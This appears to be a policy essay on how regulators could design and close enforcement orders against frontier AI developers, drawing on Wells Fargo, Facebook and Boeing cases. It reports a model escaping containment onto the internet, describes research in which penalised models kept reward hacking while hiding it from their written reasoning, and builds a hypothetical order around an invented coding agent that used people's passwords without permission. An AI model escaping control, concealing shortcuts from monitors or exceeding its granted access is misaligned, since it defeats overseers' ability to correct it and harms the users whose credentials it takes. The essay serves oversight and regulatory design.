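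Wells Fargo could have paid a fine and moved on, but the asset cap cost it more each year as its rivals grew, and the bank could end it only by finishing the required work. Replacing directors wasn't enough, since the bank agreed to replace four in 2018, yet in December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling loans and accounts, partly through practices that had continued under the cap. The cap may also have lasted so long because good governance is hard to measure. An AI regulator could similarly limit the size of a developer's new training runs, but should make lifting the limit depend on something more specific, such as passing a containment test.

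### Monitors and repeat violations

Facebook's case shows how little a weak monitor can achieve. In August 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order that forbade the company to mislead users about privacy and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The order carried no fine, but the FTC could seek one for any later breach.

The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for the two years to February 2017 and found that Facebook's controls were working. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The public found out in March 2018. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty for breaking the 2012 order, about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year. Two of the five commissioners objected that the settlement did not change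 Facebook's business model.

The new order required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee of directors and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. It also let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, who had to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking this order too, and said the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. The second assessor was apparently better at finding problems than the first, but neither better assessment nor the new committee guaranteed that Facebook would fix them.

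In January 2021, Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the US aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, a model that had crashed twice. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge after three years if it kept its promises. The prosecutors decided that an outside monitor was unnecessary, partly because they thought the misconduct wasn't widespread, so Boeing at first reported on its own progress.

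On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disagreed, but then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024, partly over how the government would choose the monitor. In 2025 prosecutors settled for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and compliance spending, with a consultant instead of a monitor. The judge dismissed the charge that November, even though he thought the deal didn't hold Boeing accountable.

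The government threatened Boeing with a severe penalty, prosecution, if it breached its agreement, but never took the company to trial. A conviction could have hurt a company that builds military aircraft and employs well over 100,000 people. Governments may soon depend just as heavily on frontier developers, so a closing agreement needs a penalty for relapse that the regulator would use, such as suspending one feature.

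### What OpenAI says it changed

By November 2026, OpenAI had made many changes that no regulator had ordered. In August it paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the company's first pause over safety. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, and it thought its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level.

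The model then escaped onto the live internet on 20 September. OpenAI's safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the training run was safe, had wrongly assumed that it couldn't. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Its conditions for restarting were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run more attack tests. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that the Chinese technology site IT之家 puts at 11 days in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

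In its November policy, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it continually tests the containment. This rule doesn't cover models its employees use. IT之家 reports that staff can give those models access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and the models' own behaviour in those cases.

OpenAI announced its halt system, Control Room, on 9 November. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once somebody stops a job, Control Room refuses its requests, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored permissions that let the system handle many requests, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) says that if Control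 Room fails, it refuses every request.

Those 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the September run took hours to stop because it didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Control Room fixes the technical part of that failure, but it fixes the confusion only if the monitor can order a halt by itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says it can. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

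An outsider could verify most of these changes, but only if OpenAI granted access or a regulator compelled it to.

| Change | What the public can see now | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's own dates | Compare computing logs with electricity use, and find out when the wider pause began |
| Training without live internet | OpenAI's statement | Have an outside team try to get out of the training environment |
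| Continual containment tests | OpenAI's statement | Plant a harmless gap and see whether the tests find it |
| Halt system | The 35-second claim | Trigger an alert without warning and time everything up to the last output |
| Safety cases | General guidelines and one disclosed failure | Choose jobs at random and test the riskiest assumption in each case |
| Release reviews | Releases that OpenAI cancels publicly | Read the review of a model it did release and compare it with later incidents |

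The safety cases deserve the closest check because every research job that uses AI agents now needs an approved one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September case shows that one wrong assumption can defeat a safety case.

The release reviews have had one visible result. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's wishes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Giving up a planned release is costly, so the cancellation is better evidence than a policy document, but it doesn't show whether the reviews catch every bad model.

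### Who is checking OpenAI now

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what OpenAI's four outside assessors will do. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of this type. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. The assessors may get access to source code, training data and unreleased models. None of them seems assigned to test the network restrictions or the halt system, which matter most for preventing another escape.

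thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that Sam Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six has four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them.

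This is still more than most developers allow, but it is a contract between OpenAI and its assessors. A regulator closing a case would want to choose the assessor and receive the unredacted report. OpenAI would find it awkward to object, since its chief scientist was among 22 experts who in September asked policymakers to place auditors inside frontier developers.

California could also ask OpenAI to add its new safeguards to the Frontier Governance Framework the company published in May (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would then risk a fine under SB 53 if it quietly dropped one of them.

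### When a fix only hides the problem

A developer can make a defect harder to see without making it rarer. Google's October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

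A regulator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

This was one small run, and a production model might behave differently. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports something similar in openly available models. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning made it look as though they were solving the task. The researchers had not set out to penalise honest reasoning, so a developer could cause this by accident.

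*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against its monitors for this reason. A regulator should ask any developer whether it trained on its monitors' output. The regulator should also judge a fix by the model's behaviour, which may have stayed the same even if the model's explanation changed. Since models often recognise tests, the regulator needs logs from real use as well.

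A developer also can't prove a fix works by pointing out that it penalised the bad behaviour in training. OpenAI says its training already correctly penalised the behaviour behind the September escape, but the model did it anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

### A model closing order

Larkfield, an invented company, makes the coding agent that used other people's passwords. It has missed two deadlines but now accepts the finding. The regulator could close the case on these terms:

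1. Within seven days, Larkfield blocks the agent from any password its user hasn't given it. Within six weeks, it retrains the model to stop trying to use such passwords, and it keeps the block afterwards.
2. A laboratory gives the retrained model 47,500 tasks in copies of customers' systems that contain decoy passwords, with the block switched off. The model passes if it uses a decoy no more than once, according to the system logs. Larkfield may not see the tasks beforehand or train on them. The laboratory tests the block separately.
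3. The regulator chooses the laboratory and Larkfield pays for it. The laboratory may question any employee and read internal messages about the defect. Larkfield can correct factual errors, but it can't delay the report, which goes to the regulator and Larkfield's board on the same day.
4. For 12 months, Larkfield reports every known case in which the agent used or tried to use a password without permission. A named executive signs each monthly report. The laboratory checks a sample of the logs, repeats the test on each new model before release and holds two unannounced drills, in which Larkfield must stop the agent within 30 minutes of an alert.
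5. If a new model fails, Larkfield doesn't release it. If the agent on sale fails, Larkfield suspends it within 24 hours and pays €5 million for each week it is late in doing so. If Larkfield hides an incident, the 12 months start again and the regulator can seek the full penalty for the original defect.
6. If Larkfield meets these terms for 12 months and at least one new model has passed the test, the regulator closes the case in writing within 30 days and ends the extra checks.

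The model is tested without the block because a working block could hide that the model is still unsafe. If Larkfield later removed the block by mistake, the retraining would be the only protection left.

The weekly payment has to exceed what Larkfield earns by keeping the agent on sale. When the agent earns €3 million a week, a €5 million payment is enough, but a more popular agent would require a larger one. Larkfield could agree to such payments in a settlement in California. The AI Act sets no rate for them, so the European Commission would probably have to reopen the case and restrict the agent instead.
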